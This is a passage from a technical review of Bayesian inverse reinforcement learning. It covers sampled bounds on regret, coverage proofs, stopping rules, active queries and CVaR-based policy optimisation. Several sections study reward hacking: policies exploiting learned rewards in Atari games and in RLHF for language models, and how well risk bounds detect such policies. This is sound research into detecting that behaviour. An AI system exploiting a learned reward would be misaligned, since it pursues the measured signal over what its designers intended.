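*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) shows that a chain may represent the middle of a distribution well and its tails badly. It therefore recommends computing a separate effective sample size for tail quantiles, which a VaR bound uses. It also recommends running at least four chains from different starting points and requiring an effective sample size above 400. If the posterior has several separate clusters of plausible rewards, a single chain may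 stay in one of them and still appear to have converged, and its effective sample size can be a drastic overestimate.

Trinh and colleagues rely on Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the chain converges quickly. That proof requires rewards that shrink as the number of states grows, but Trinh and colleagues, like Brown and Niekum, keep the size of the weight vector fixed. An engineer therefore has to check convergence in each application.

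Effective samples can take a long time to generate. When Bajgar and colleagues compared their ValueWalk sampler with the original PolicyWalk on a small grid, they collected a million samples from PolicyWalk and 1,000 from ValueWalk, because PolicyWalk's samples were much more correlated. On a 12 × 12 grid with a separate reward for each of its 144 states, one effective sample took PolicyWalk 246 seconds and ValueWalk 0.77 seconds. At those rates, the 299 effective samples needed for a bound at α = 0.99 take more than 20 hours with PolicyWalk and about four minutes with ValueWalk.

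### Sampling confidence, posterior probability and coverage

A bound computed this way comes with two percentages, and users are likely to want a third.

Sampling confidence concerns the randomness of the draws from the posterior. If the engineer repeated the MCMC run many times with the same demonstrations, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or above the posterior's VaR. More samples bring the bound closer to that VaR, but they don't correct errors in the posterior itself.

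Posterior probability is the probability that the regret is at most b, given the demonstrations and the model. If b is the exact VaR at 0.95, this probability is at least 95%. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantee in this form. It calls a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the reward posterior. The paper's δ is therefore the tail of the posterior, which is 1 − α in the notation used here, and does not depend on the number of samples.

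Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the bound holds for the true reward function. A hospital that buys a hundred robots, each with its own bound, can use coverage to estimate how many will do worse than promised. Coverage can differ widely from posterior probability. A learner with a badly chosen prior may assign 95% probability to a bound that fails in nearly every trial.

### When coverage follows from the posterior

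On average the two agree if the assumptions of the model are literally true. Suppose nature draws the true reward function R∗ from the prior, and the demonstrator then produces demonstrations D with exactly the probabilities in the likelihood. The learner computes a policy π from D and draws N independent samples from the posterior. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(R∗) × P(D | R∗) = P(D) × P(R∗ | D)

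The left side describes the order in which the trial was generated. The right side shows that drawing the demonstrations first, and then the true reward function from the posterior, would give the same distribution of trials. Given D, the true reward function and the N samples are therefore N + 1 independent draws from the posterior. The policy is fixed once D is known, so the N + 1 regrets are also independent draws from a single distribution. If there are no ties, the true regret is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 positions when the regrets are sorted.

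The bound Y_k fails when at least k of the sampled regrets are lower than the true one. The true regret then occupies one of the top N + 1 − k places, which leaves

coverage = k / (N + 1)

Ties can only raise coverage. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) proves the statement about places for quantities that depend only on the unknown parameters. The regret of a learned policy also depends on the demonstrations. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to such quantities. Both papers use the result to test software.

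The table gives k from the exact binomial sum at 95% sampling confidence, with the coverage that follows.

| Independent samples | k for α = 0.95 | Average coverage | k for α = 0.99 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 98.3% | none | – |
| 299 | 291 | 97.0% | 299 | 99.7% |
| 495 | 479 | 96.6% | 494 | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 4,776 | 95.5% | 4,962 | 99.2% |

Actual coverage is above 95%, higher than the roughly 90% that multiplying the two percentages (0.95 × 0.95) would suggest. This is because the bound usually lies above the VaR, and the excess is largest when there are few samples. Brown and Niekum's k = 478 gives a coverage of 478/496 = 96.4%, so their indexing error lowers coverage by only 0.2 percentage points.

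The proof requires that the policy depend on the true reward function only through the demonstrations, and that the policy be fixed before the learner draws the samples for the bound. If an engineer compares many policies on the same 495 samples and keeps the one with the lowest bound, that bound will be low partly because of chance in those samples. Drawing fresh samples for the final bound avoids this problem.

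The result is also an average over reward functions, and coverage for one particular true reward can be far lower. Suppose a robot's route crosses red ground, the demonstrations reveal nothing about the penalty for red, and the regret equals that penalty. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the VaR at 0.95 is always 0.95. This bound always fails for an owner whose true penalty is 0.97 and always holds for one whose penalty is 0.5. Coverage is 95% only across owners whose penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hoeffding-type bounds do not have this weakness.

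### Accuracy in random gridworlds

Brown and Niekum measured the bound's coverage, which they call accuracy, on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. Coverage was 98% at α = 0.95 and 100% at α = 0.99. They drew the true feature weights at random from the surface on which the absolute values sum to 1, and the sampler assumed a uniform prior over the same surface.

These results are close to the 96.4% and 99.6% expected from the proof. With 200 gridworlds, chance moves the first figure by about 1.3 points in either direction. A bound with 99.6% true coverage would hold in all 200 about 45% of the time, and even one with 98.5% coverage would do so about 5% of the time. The test therefore cannot establish that the stricter bound reaches 99%.

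The agreement is unsurprising, because the true rewards came from the prior that the sampler assumed. The optimal demonstrations also matched the likelihood closely, since a softmax expert with β = 100 rarely makes a large mistake. The test is good evidence that the sampler worked and that 495 correlated samples were enough in these gridworlds. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform with a person whose preferences and mistakes don't follow a known distribution.

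Trinh and colleagues found similarly high accuracy for their bounds on normalised regret in 5 × 5 gridworlds with four features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. After five or six demonstrations, both the bounds and the amount by which they exceeded the true regret were close to zero. High accuracy is easier to reach at that stage, since any bound holds for an optimal policy.

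### Deliberately worsened policies

In a harder test, Brown and Niekum used deliberately bad policies. They took the optimal policy for the true reward function, picked X of the 81 states at random and changed the policy's action in each to a non-optimal one. They tried seven values of X from 0 to 64, each on 200 gridworlds, with either one or nine optimal demonstrations.

With X = 0, every bound held because the true regret was zero. With one demonstration, accuracy fell as X grew for every bound except the one at α = 0.99. With nine demonstrations, accuracy also tended to fall, but it stayed above 95% even when the policy was wrong in 64 states (79% of the grid).

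The proof does not apply to this test, because Brown and Niekum built the policies from the true reward function, and the learner had seen only the demonstrations. Every altered action is a mistake under the true reward, but some may be harmless or even correct under a sampled reward that differs from it. The policy therefore tends to have lower regret under the samples than under the true reward, which lowers the bound. After nine demonstrations, most samples resemble the true reward and the discrepancy is small. The same problem could arise in practice if someone who knows the true reward supplies a policy that exploits what the demonstrations left undetermined. An engineer who must bound a policy of unknown origin from very few demonstrations has reason to prefer α = 0.99.

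### Coverage in recent work

Newer studies of Bayesian IRL have tested coverage for the rewards themselves. In a 2026 comparison on 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues computed a 90% credible interval for each state's reward, meaning a range containing 90% of the posterior probability, and counted how often the true reward lay inside. The rewards came from a Gaussian distribution and the expert followed the softmax model with β = 2, so coverage should be close to 90% for a correct posterior. Coverage was 88.8% for ValueWalk's samples and 90.1% for QVIRL, the paper's own approximation, each with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. ValueWalk's shortfall is small, but at three standard errors it is probably not due to chance. Slightly too few samples in the tails would produce such a shortfall.

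Good intervals for single states do not guarantee a good bound on regret. Regret adds up rewards along whole routes, so it also depends on how the uncertainties in different states are correlated, which single-state intervals do not capture. The 2025 study of PAC policies by Bajgar and colleagues tracked regret directly. In 10 × 10 gridworlds with two starting states, their method reached zero true regret within 50 queries to the expert. By then, the posterior probability of a regret above 0.1 had also fallen to 10%. They ran 16 random instances of each experiment, which is enough to compare methods but too few to measure coverage, because a bound that holds 90% of the time would hold in all 16 instances nearly one time in five.

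In the tests on single states, the older approximation by Chan and van der Schaar had serious coverage failures. Bajgar and colleagues ran it on the same 100 gridworlds, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

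## Ranking policies and deciding when demonstrations suffice

An engineer can choose between policies using only the order of their bounds, but deciding that a robot has seen enough demonstrations requires comparing a bound with a threshold, so its size matters too. The evidence for these two uses differs in strength.

### Ranking three drivers after one demonstration

Brown and Niekum tested ranking in their driving simulator, where a car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and must change lanes to avoid collisions. They built three policies, all of which avoid driving off-road. "Right-safe" avoids other cars and prefers the right lane, "on-road" ignores other cars and changes lanes at random, and "nasty" tries to hit cars. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. The simulator had no true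 reward function, so they used the number of collisions to determine the correct order. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Sampled bound on regret (VaR at 0.95) | Worst-case feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The sampled bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound puts the only safe policy last. With γ = 0.9, each policy has 10 units of discounted time to divide among the lanes. The demonstrator spread this time over three lanes, while right-safe spends most of it in one. Its largest feature-count gap is therefore in a lane feature, and the worst-case reward function puts all its weight there. Collisions take up fewer steps, so even a policy that seeks them out has a smaller gap. The demonstration makes such a reward function unlikely,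 because a driver who cared strongly about lanes would not change them at random.

This ranking is useful even though nobody can say whether a regret of 0.85 is acceptable. Multiplying every reward sample by ten would multiply all three bounds by ten and leave their order unchanged. The engineer only has to compute all the bounds from the same samples with the same scaling rule. But the averages don't show how often a single demonstration gives the correct order, and the gap between 0.85 and 1.09 is small.

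Two separate bounds also don't show how likely one policy is to be better than the other. The engineer can estimate this by calculating the difference in return, w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)), under every sample and counting how often it is positive. In the two-plan example, the detour has the better VaR of return, but the shortcut earns more under 16 of the 20 samples.

### Detecting policies that exploit the learned reward

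A learned reward function may reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the demonstrations. A policy can then get a high predicted return without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Brown, Coleman and colleagues tested whether a lower bound on return can detect such policies in Atari games.

Bayesian REX starts from 12 recordings of mediocre play and the 66 pairwise preferences among them. The preferences come from the game score, which the learner does not otherwise receive. A neural network learns to compress the game screen into 64 features, and MCMC then samples feature weights that fit the preferences. The bound is the 5th percentile of the sampled returns, without a margin for sampling error. Returns in this experiment are undiscounted sums over a whole game, so long games can accumulate large totals.

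For each game, the researchers trained an agent on the true score and saved four versions of it, from the weakest (A) to the strongest (D). They also added a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this policy survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

| Beam Rider policy | Game score | Game length | Predicted mean return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
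| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The idle policy has the highest predicted mean return of the five policies but by far the worst bound, because an idle step is slightly good under some reward samples and slightly bad under others. Over almost 100,000 idle steps, this small difference adds up to a very large spread in return.

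In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the same check fails. One policy in the table, trained on the most probable reward function, plays far better than the others. The table's last column gives the bounds after the researchers added two ranked recordings.

| Breakout policy | Game score | Predicted mean return | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
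| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The idle policy, which never releases the ball, has a higher bound than policy A, even though A scores a little. The best player has the lowest bound of all, −370.2. The best of the 12 recordings scored only 32, so none of them showed what happens when the ball reaches the top layers of bricks. Brown, Coleman and colleagues explain that the rankings can't rule out that the player should hit only the lower layers. The best player's bound may well be valid, since it means only that the return is probably no lower, but it is useless for ranking because it reflects how unfamiliar the play is.

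The researchers then added one run by the best player, ranked above the 12 recordings, and one idle run, ranked below them. With these additions, the bounds put all six policies in the order of their scores. The repair takes little work, but someone had to suspect both policies first. The test also covered the same two policies that the new rankings described, so it doesn't show that the bound would detect a different exploit.

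The failure was much larger in Seaquest, a submarine game. The idle policy's bound was 842.5, while no policy that played the game had a bound above 25.4. Adding one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. It also put policies B and D in the wrong order, with new bounds of 2.0 for B and 1.5 for D, although D scores more.

### Reward uncertainty in language models

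Exploited rewards are also a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward function learned from people's preferences. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one Bayesian way of handling uncertain rewards makes the problem worse. It treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, where τ sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards and converting back gives an effective reward of

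τ log E[ exp(r/τ) ]

which is never below the mean reward, because the exponential function is convex. For example, if a response's reward is equally likely to be −2 or 0 and τ = 1, the mean is −1 but the effective reward is about −0.57. Training would then favour this response over one with a certain reward of −0.8. A lower bound does the opposite and penalises uncertainty.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. It measures uncertainty with a second network instead of reward samples. This network learns to predict the features of familiar responses, and a large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar. The paper reports that this reduces reward hacking, and proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting. But a penalty for unfamiliarity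 alone does not depend on whether new behaviour is good or bad, and the best Breakout player was also unfamiliar.

### When the ranking is reliable

The Atari rankings were most reliable when the policies played games of similar length and had not been trained on the learned reward. Length matters because a small positive reward at every step makes any long game look good. The prior used by Brown, Coleman and colleagues strengthens this effect because it excludes weights that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative return.

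In both Space Invaders and the racing game Enduro, the bounds ranked all seven tested policies in order of their scores. These results are weak evidence that the bounds measure skill, because game length alone gives almost the same rankings, with one tie in Enduro and one swapped pair in Space Invaders.

Recordings of equal length are a better test. One of the researchers played Beam Rider well, badly, while only pretending to attack, and while seeking out enemy bullets. All four recordings lasted 1,000 steps, and their bounds (5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8) were in the same order as their scores. In Space Invaders, a player who hid without shooting had a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 of a player who scored 315 points in a shorter game. When the researchers used only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring players had the three highest bounds.

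Dividing each bound by the average game length is a simple check on this effect. In Seaquest, the idle policy's 842.5 becomes 0.008 per step, below the 0.010 to 0.011 of the policies that play. In Breakout, the idle policy also falls below policies A to D. But the best Breakout player remains last, because its low bound comes from unfamiliar situations as well as a long game. Return per step is also a poor measure of performance when surviving longer is part of the task, so it is only a diagnostic.

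Even when games are the same length, the bound can still misrank a policy trained on the learned reward. In a Beam Rider test with every game cut to 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5. A policy trained with Bayesian REX earned only 649 points but had a bound of 38.1. Training had found behaviour that the reward samples overvalue, and the bound overvalued it too because it came from the same posterior. A third policy, which survived by moving left and right between the enemies' lines of fire, scored 2.2 points, and the bound correctly ranked it last.

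The ranking also depends on the features. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, used features trained only to predict the rankings and scaled the weights differently. Its bound correctly gave the idle Breakout policy a low value, −134.9, and the best player the highest, 75.7. In Enduro, it gave the lowest value to the policy with the highest score. The 2020 version failed in Breakout and succeeded in Enduro, although both versions used the same 12 recordings for each game. An engineer can therefore repeat a ranking with different features and distrust any part that changes.

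Brown and Niekum recommend using the bounds mainly to compare policies, because the scale of the true reward is unknown. Comparing policies avoids this problem, but the comparison can still be wrong because of game length, unfamiliar behaviour or training on the learned reward.

### Deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations

For their stopping rule, Trinh and colleagues use normalised regret, where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random behaviour. After each demonstration, the robot

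1. draws new reward samples from the updated posterior,
2. computes the optimal policy for the most probable reward function,
3. bounds the VaR of this policy's normalised regret, and
4. stops if the bound is at most a threshold ε chosen by the user, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 with α = 0.95 in four simulated environments. In the two environments with discrete states, a gridworld and a driving task, each demonstration is the optimal action in one randomly chosen state. In the two continuous environments, a lunar lander and a robot that must avoid lava, each demonstration is a complete optimal trajectory.

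Trinh and colleagues knew of no earlier stopping rules for this problem, so they adapted two from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets aside every i-th demonstration and stops when the policy matches every action set aside. Neither rule estimates how much a wrong action would reduce performance.

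They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP counts the cases in which the robot stops with a true regret of at most ε. FP counts the cases in which it stops too early, and FN those in which it continues although its policy is already good enough. A perfect rule has an F1 score of 1. A rule that stops correctly in 95 of 100 trials scores 0.974, whether it stops too early in the other 5 or fails to stop when it should. F1 should not be the only criterion, because an unnecessary request for a demonstration does a hospital much less harm than a robot that starts work too early.

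The regret rule had F1 scores near 1 for all thresholds in the discrete environments, and high scores in the continuous ones. It was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule, but its accuracy did not differ significantly from the validation rule's. It needed fewer demonstrations than the validation rule, at least 25% fewer in the discrete environments. The convergence rule needed fewer still in the discrete environments, with a median difference of 12%, but was much less accurate. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed the fewest.

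A second version of the rule stops when the robot is confident of a given percentage improvement over a default policy.

| Required improvement | F1, discrete environments | F1, continuous environments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Higher requirements cause more false negatives because the bound is conservative, so the robot sometimes fails to recognise that its policy is already good enough. The robot needed to see the correct action in about 67% of states in the discrete environments, and about six trajectories in the continuous ones. Trinh and colleagues report similar numbers for the regret rule. The high accuracy in the discrete environments is less impressive given that a robot that has seen the correct action in two thirds of the states has little left to infer.

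Repeated checking adds a risk that the F1 scores do not measure separately. With an exact posterior, stopping early causes no bias, because the posterior depends on the demonstrations and not on the plan for collecting them. But each new set of reward samples has up to a 5% chance of giving a bound below the posterior's VaR, and over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one such bound can reach 40%. Such a bound causes a wrong stop only if it falls below the threshold while the VaR is above it. Before stopping, the robot can draw a fresh, larger set of samples and require that the new bound also meet the threshold.

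### The user study

Trinh and colleagues also tested the rules with 11 people recruited on a university campus. Each participant taught a simulated robot six times, once with each rule in each of two tasks, the gridworld and driving, without knowing which rule was in use. The regret threshold was 0.3. The researchers gave participants a reward function in the gridworld, but participants wrote their own in the driving task. After the robot stopped, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they intended.

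| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks. The differences in ratings were not significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The study had too few participants to establish that people preferred the regret rule's policies or to rule out a considerable preference. The ratings also don't measure how often the true regret was below 0.3, which is what the rule is meant to ensure.

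At the same threshold, the participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the participants chose more informative states, though 14% of their gridworld actions and 8% of their driving actions were not optimal. In a separate simulation with a threshold of 0.5, the robot asked for more demonstrations when the ones it received were redundant or ambiguous. The rule therefore adapts to the quality of the teaching, unlike a fixed number of demonstrations.

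### Choosing the next demonstration

A robot can also choose the states in which to request demonstrations. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) calculate the regret of the robot's current policy for each possible starting state. The robot requests a demonstration in the state where the VaR of this regret is highest. It then updates the posterior and the policy, and repeats this until the highest VaR is below a threshold.

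Active Sampling, an older method, queries states where the reward samples disagree most about the best action. This can waste queries. For example, if two actions are each best under half of the samples but never differ by more than 0.01 in return, disagreement is at its maximum even though choosing the wrong action loses at most 0.01. In a small gridworld, Active Sampling queried a second time about states next to a blue cell that the robot could not avoid. The VaR rule instead queried about a yellow cell, where the answer could change the robot's route. In random 8 × 8 gridworlds with 48 features, the VaR rule also reduced average regret faster than Active Sampling.

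The VaR rule's advantage over random questions depends on the task. Brown, Cui and Niekum also let the robot show a short trajectory and ask the person which parts were good or bad. In the random gridworlds, starting these trajectories in high-VaR states was only slightly better than starting them at random, because almost every state was informative. In a gridworld with few informative states, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the VaR rule to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. A method that chooses trajectories by expected information gain learned more per question than the VaR rule. However, it took 866 seconds to choose each trajectory, compared with 0.01 seconds for the VaR rule, which matters when a person is waiting.

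They also taught a robot where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. In each round, the robot considered 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest VaR of placement error, meaning the distance between its choice and the demonstrator's. Over 100 simulated trials, these questions led to smaller errors than random questions did, and on average the VaR bound stayed above the largest actual error. Because the error in this task is a distance, an owner can easily set the threshold in centimetres without knowing anything about reward functions.

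Trinh and colleagues combined these questions with their stopping rule in the two discrete environments. Compared with demonstrations in random states, active questions reduced the share of states needed by 12.95% for the regret rule and 13.24% for the improvement rule, without loss of accuracy. These savings are much smaller than the reduction of over 60% in the user study. Although the figures come from different experiments, they suggest that a robot should not replace a good teacher's choice of examples with its own questions.

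One limitation of the VaR rule is that it searches for the largest possible loss rather than the question whose answer would reduce the loss most. In their 2025 study of PAC policies, Bajgar and colleagues instead aim to choose questions that minimise the expected regret of the final policy, which is the same as maximising its expected return. They consider several regret-based rules before settling on PAC-EIG, which chooses questions by their expected information gain about regret.

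QVIRL, the 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, extends active learning from demonstrations to larger problems, including a highway simulator and two Atari games that it learns from raw pixels. It uses a neural network to learn a distribution over optimal Q-values, and uses the uncertainty to choose where the next demonstration should start. The network learns its uncertainty only from the states in its training data. If those are only states the expert visited, the uncertainty estimates are least reliable where the robot most needs to ask for a demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, such as those the robot's current policy reaches.

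## Optimising a policy for both average and tail performance

A bound can reveal that a policy is unsafe, but it doesn't supply a better one. Engineers can also use the reward samples to construct the policy itself. BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), the method that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020, searches for the policy π that maximises

λ × mean of ψ(π, R) + (1 − λ) × CVaR of ψ(π, R)

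over the reward samples R. The performance figure ψ can be return or another measure, and the risk weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the method considers only the average, and at λ = 0 only the tail.

### Why VaR is a poor objective

The sampled bounds on regret limit VaR, but finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard for general uncertainty about rewards, as Delage and Mannor (2010) showed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. No known algorithm solves every case quickly. According to Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, the problem is NP-hard even for tasks that last only a few steps.

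VaR is hard to optimise because we don't know in advance which samples to ignore. With 2,000 reward samples and α = 0.95, VaR ignores the 100 samples on which a policy does worst. If an engineer knew which 100 samples these were for the best policy, they could easily find that policy by maximising the lowest return among the other 1,900. But there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 100 samples out of 2,000.

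Gaussian rewards are an exception. If the feature weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix V, the return μ · w is Gaussian too, and its VaR at 0.95 is

μ · m − 1.645 √(μᵀVμ)

Standard software can maximise this expression efficiently as a second-order cone programme. The exception for Gaussian posteriors rarely helps in Bayesian IRL, because researchers usually fix the norm of the weight vector, which rules out such a posterior.

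The two-plan example shows that VaR can have local maxima, which makes it hard to optimise. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p and the detour otherwise, its return is 6 − 36p under sample 1, 6 − 2p under samples 2–4, −10 + 20p under sample 5 and 6 + 4p under samples 6–20. With 20 samples and α = 0.95, VaR is the second-lowest of these returns. It is 6 for the pure detour, falls to −4.29 at p = 2/7, rises to 4.55 at p = 8/11 and ends at 4 for the pure shortcut. An algorithm that starts at p = 1/2 and improves the policy in small steps would stop at p = 8/11 and miss the better value at p = 0.

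VaR can also hide large losses, because it ignores the size of outcomes beyond the quantile. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives an example from finance. One version of a portfolio of Japanese shares and options gains at least 205,927 yen with a probability of 95%, so its VaR looks excellent, but it loses 1,183,040 yen on average in the other 5% of cases.

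*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) shows the same weakness in a pest-control simulation, where the agent had to choose pesticides without knowing exactly how the pest population would respond. A policy optimised for VaR was safer than one that planned for the average response, but it had a lower mean profit and still left a fat tail of large losses.

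### Why CVaR is easier to optimise

CVaR avoids the search over samples because of the formula given earlier:

CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

Raising σ slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall of every sample below σ, which reduces the objective by P(X < σ)/(1 − α) times that amount. Raising σ therefore increases the objective until the share of samples below it reaches 1 − α, the edge of the tail. Maximising over σ identifies the tail, so we don't have to specify in advance which samples belong to it.

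Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that one can maximise over σ and the decision at the same time. If performance is linear in the decision, the combined problem is concave, so any local maximum is global. Their 1999 proof assumes smooth distributions, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to finite sets of scenarios. In the two-plan example, CVaR at 0.95 is the lower of 6 − 36p and −10 + 20p, which has a single peak. A policy's VaR is always at least as high as its CVaR, so a high CVaR guarantees a high VaR.

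Chen and Bowling found a more general condition under which an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time. They describe an objective by the weight it gives to each percentile of a policy's performance, from the worst outcome to the best. The mean weights all percentiles equally, CVaR weights only the lowest ones, and VaR puts all its weight on a single percentile. The condition is that the weight never increases from worse percentiles to better ones, and changes smoothly apart from a limited number of jumps. VaR violates it by giving no weight to the percentiles below the one it measures. BROIL's blend satisfies it, with a high constant weight in the tail and a lower constant weight elsewhere.

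### The linear programme

A policy's return is not a linear function of its action probabilities, because an action in one state affects which states come later. It is linear in the occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, so the return under reward sample Rᵢ is

ρ(π, Rᵢ) = Σ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

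The frequencies must be consistent with the environment. The discounted number of visits to a state has to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states:

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), for every state s

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states. Every set of non-negative numbers that satisfies these flow constraints belongs to a policy. To recover it, one divides u(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a in that state. In a state that the policy never reaches, the total is zero and the choice of action is left open.

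The remaining non-linear part is the shortfall (σ − ψᵢ)₊, where ψᵢ is the performance figure under sample i. A slack variable zᵢ for each of the N samples replaces it, with the constraints

zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0

The programme then chooses u, σ and z to maximise

λ × (1/N) Σᵢ ψᵢ + (1 − λ) × [ σ − Σᵢ zᵢ / (N(1 − α)) ]

subject to the flow constraints, the slack constraints and u ≥ 0. Because the slack variables reduce the objective, the solver makes each as small as its constraints allow, which is the shortfall itself.

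The slack term needs a minus sign. Brown and colleagues subtract the shortfalls in the main text, but the versions for standard solvers in their appendix have a plus sign. With a plus sign and λ below 1, the solver could increase the objective without limit by making the slack variables larger, so the problem would have no optimal solution. Anyone who implements the method from the appendix has to correct the sign.

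With S states, A actions and N reward samples, the programme has SA + N + 1 variables and can be solved in time polynomial in its size. This is possible because changing the reward function doesn't change how often a fixed policy visits each state and takes each action there, so all the samples share one set of occupancy frequencies. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, each sample has its own set, and all the sets must come from a single policy. Lobo and colleagues show that optimising the same blend of mean and CVaR is then NP-hard.

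### The two-plan example

Solving the programme for the two-plan example at α = 0.95 gives a policy that takes the shortcut with probability 2/7.

| Policy | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5.2 | 6 | −10 |
| Shortcut with probability 2/7 | 5.74 | −4.29 | −4.29 |
| Shortcut | 7.1 | 4 | −30 |

The mixture has a better CVaR than either plan because the plans fail under different samples. At p = 2/7, the returns under samples 1 and 5 are equal, and any change in p lowers one of them. Per unit of p, increasing p further raises the mean return by 1.9 and lowers CVaR by 36. This improves the objective only if 1.9λ > 36(1 − λ), so the pure shortcut is optimal when λ exceeds 36/37.9, or about 0.95, and the mixture is optimal for every lower λ. The pure detour is never optimal, because the mixture has a higher mean and CVaR.

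However, the mixture has the worst VaR of the three policies. VaR at 0.95 excludes the detour's only bad sample, which makes up 5% of the total, but the mixture has two moderately bad samples and only one of them is excluded. An engineer who optimises for CVaR and then reports a VaR bound may therefore get a worse bound, even though the policy does what the objective required.

Randomising also helps only on average over many runs. If sample 1 is the true reward function, two runs in seven still end with a return of −30. This may be acceptable in a factory that repeats a task thousands of times, but may not be in a hospital that treats a patient once. Lobo and colleagues add that randomising outside a clinical trial may be unethical, and that randomised policies are hard to evaluate and diagnose after deployment.

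If the robot must commit to one of the two plans, the comparison is simple, and the detour is better when λ is below 20/21.9, or about 0.91. In larger problems, ruling out randomisation can make optimisation much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) studied a related worst-case model, in which only a limited number of states can have rewards that deviate from their expected values. Efficient algorithms already existed for finding the best randomised policy, but Wu and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only a single reward at the end of the task can deviate.

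### Optimising return or margin

Brown and colleagues use either return or margin as the performance measure in the programme. Margin is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return, which is constant for each sample, so the programme remains linear. These constants do not change which policy has the best mean, so the two objectives agree at λ = 1. They can disagree at lower values of λ because the constants affect which samples make up the tail.

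The margin objective favours imitation. A policy that matches the demonstrator's estimated feature counts has a margin of 0 under every sample, so if such a policy exists, the optimal value of the blend is at least 0. In the two-plan example, if the demonstrator took the detour, the CVaR of the margin is −36p, and the robot should also take the detour unless λ exceeds 0.95. If the demonstrator took the shortcut, the robot should take it too, for every λ. With the same samples, the return objective gives the 2/7 mixture in both cases.

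The margin is therefore a sensible objective when the demonstrator is competent and the main danger is doing worse than the demonstrator. Return is more suitable when the demonstrations are poor or there are none, as in Brown and colleagues' first experiment.

### Machine replacement

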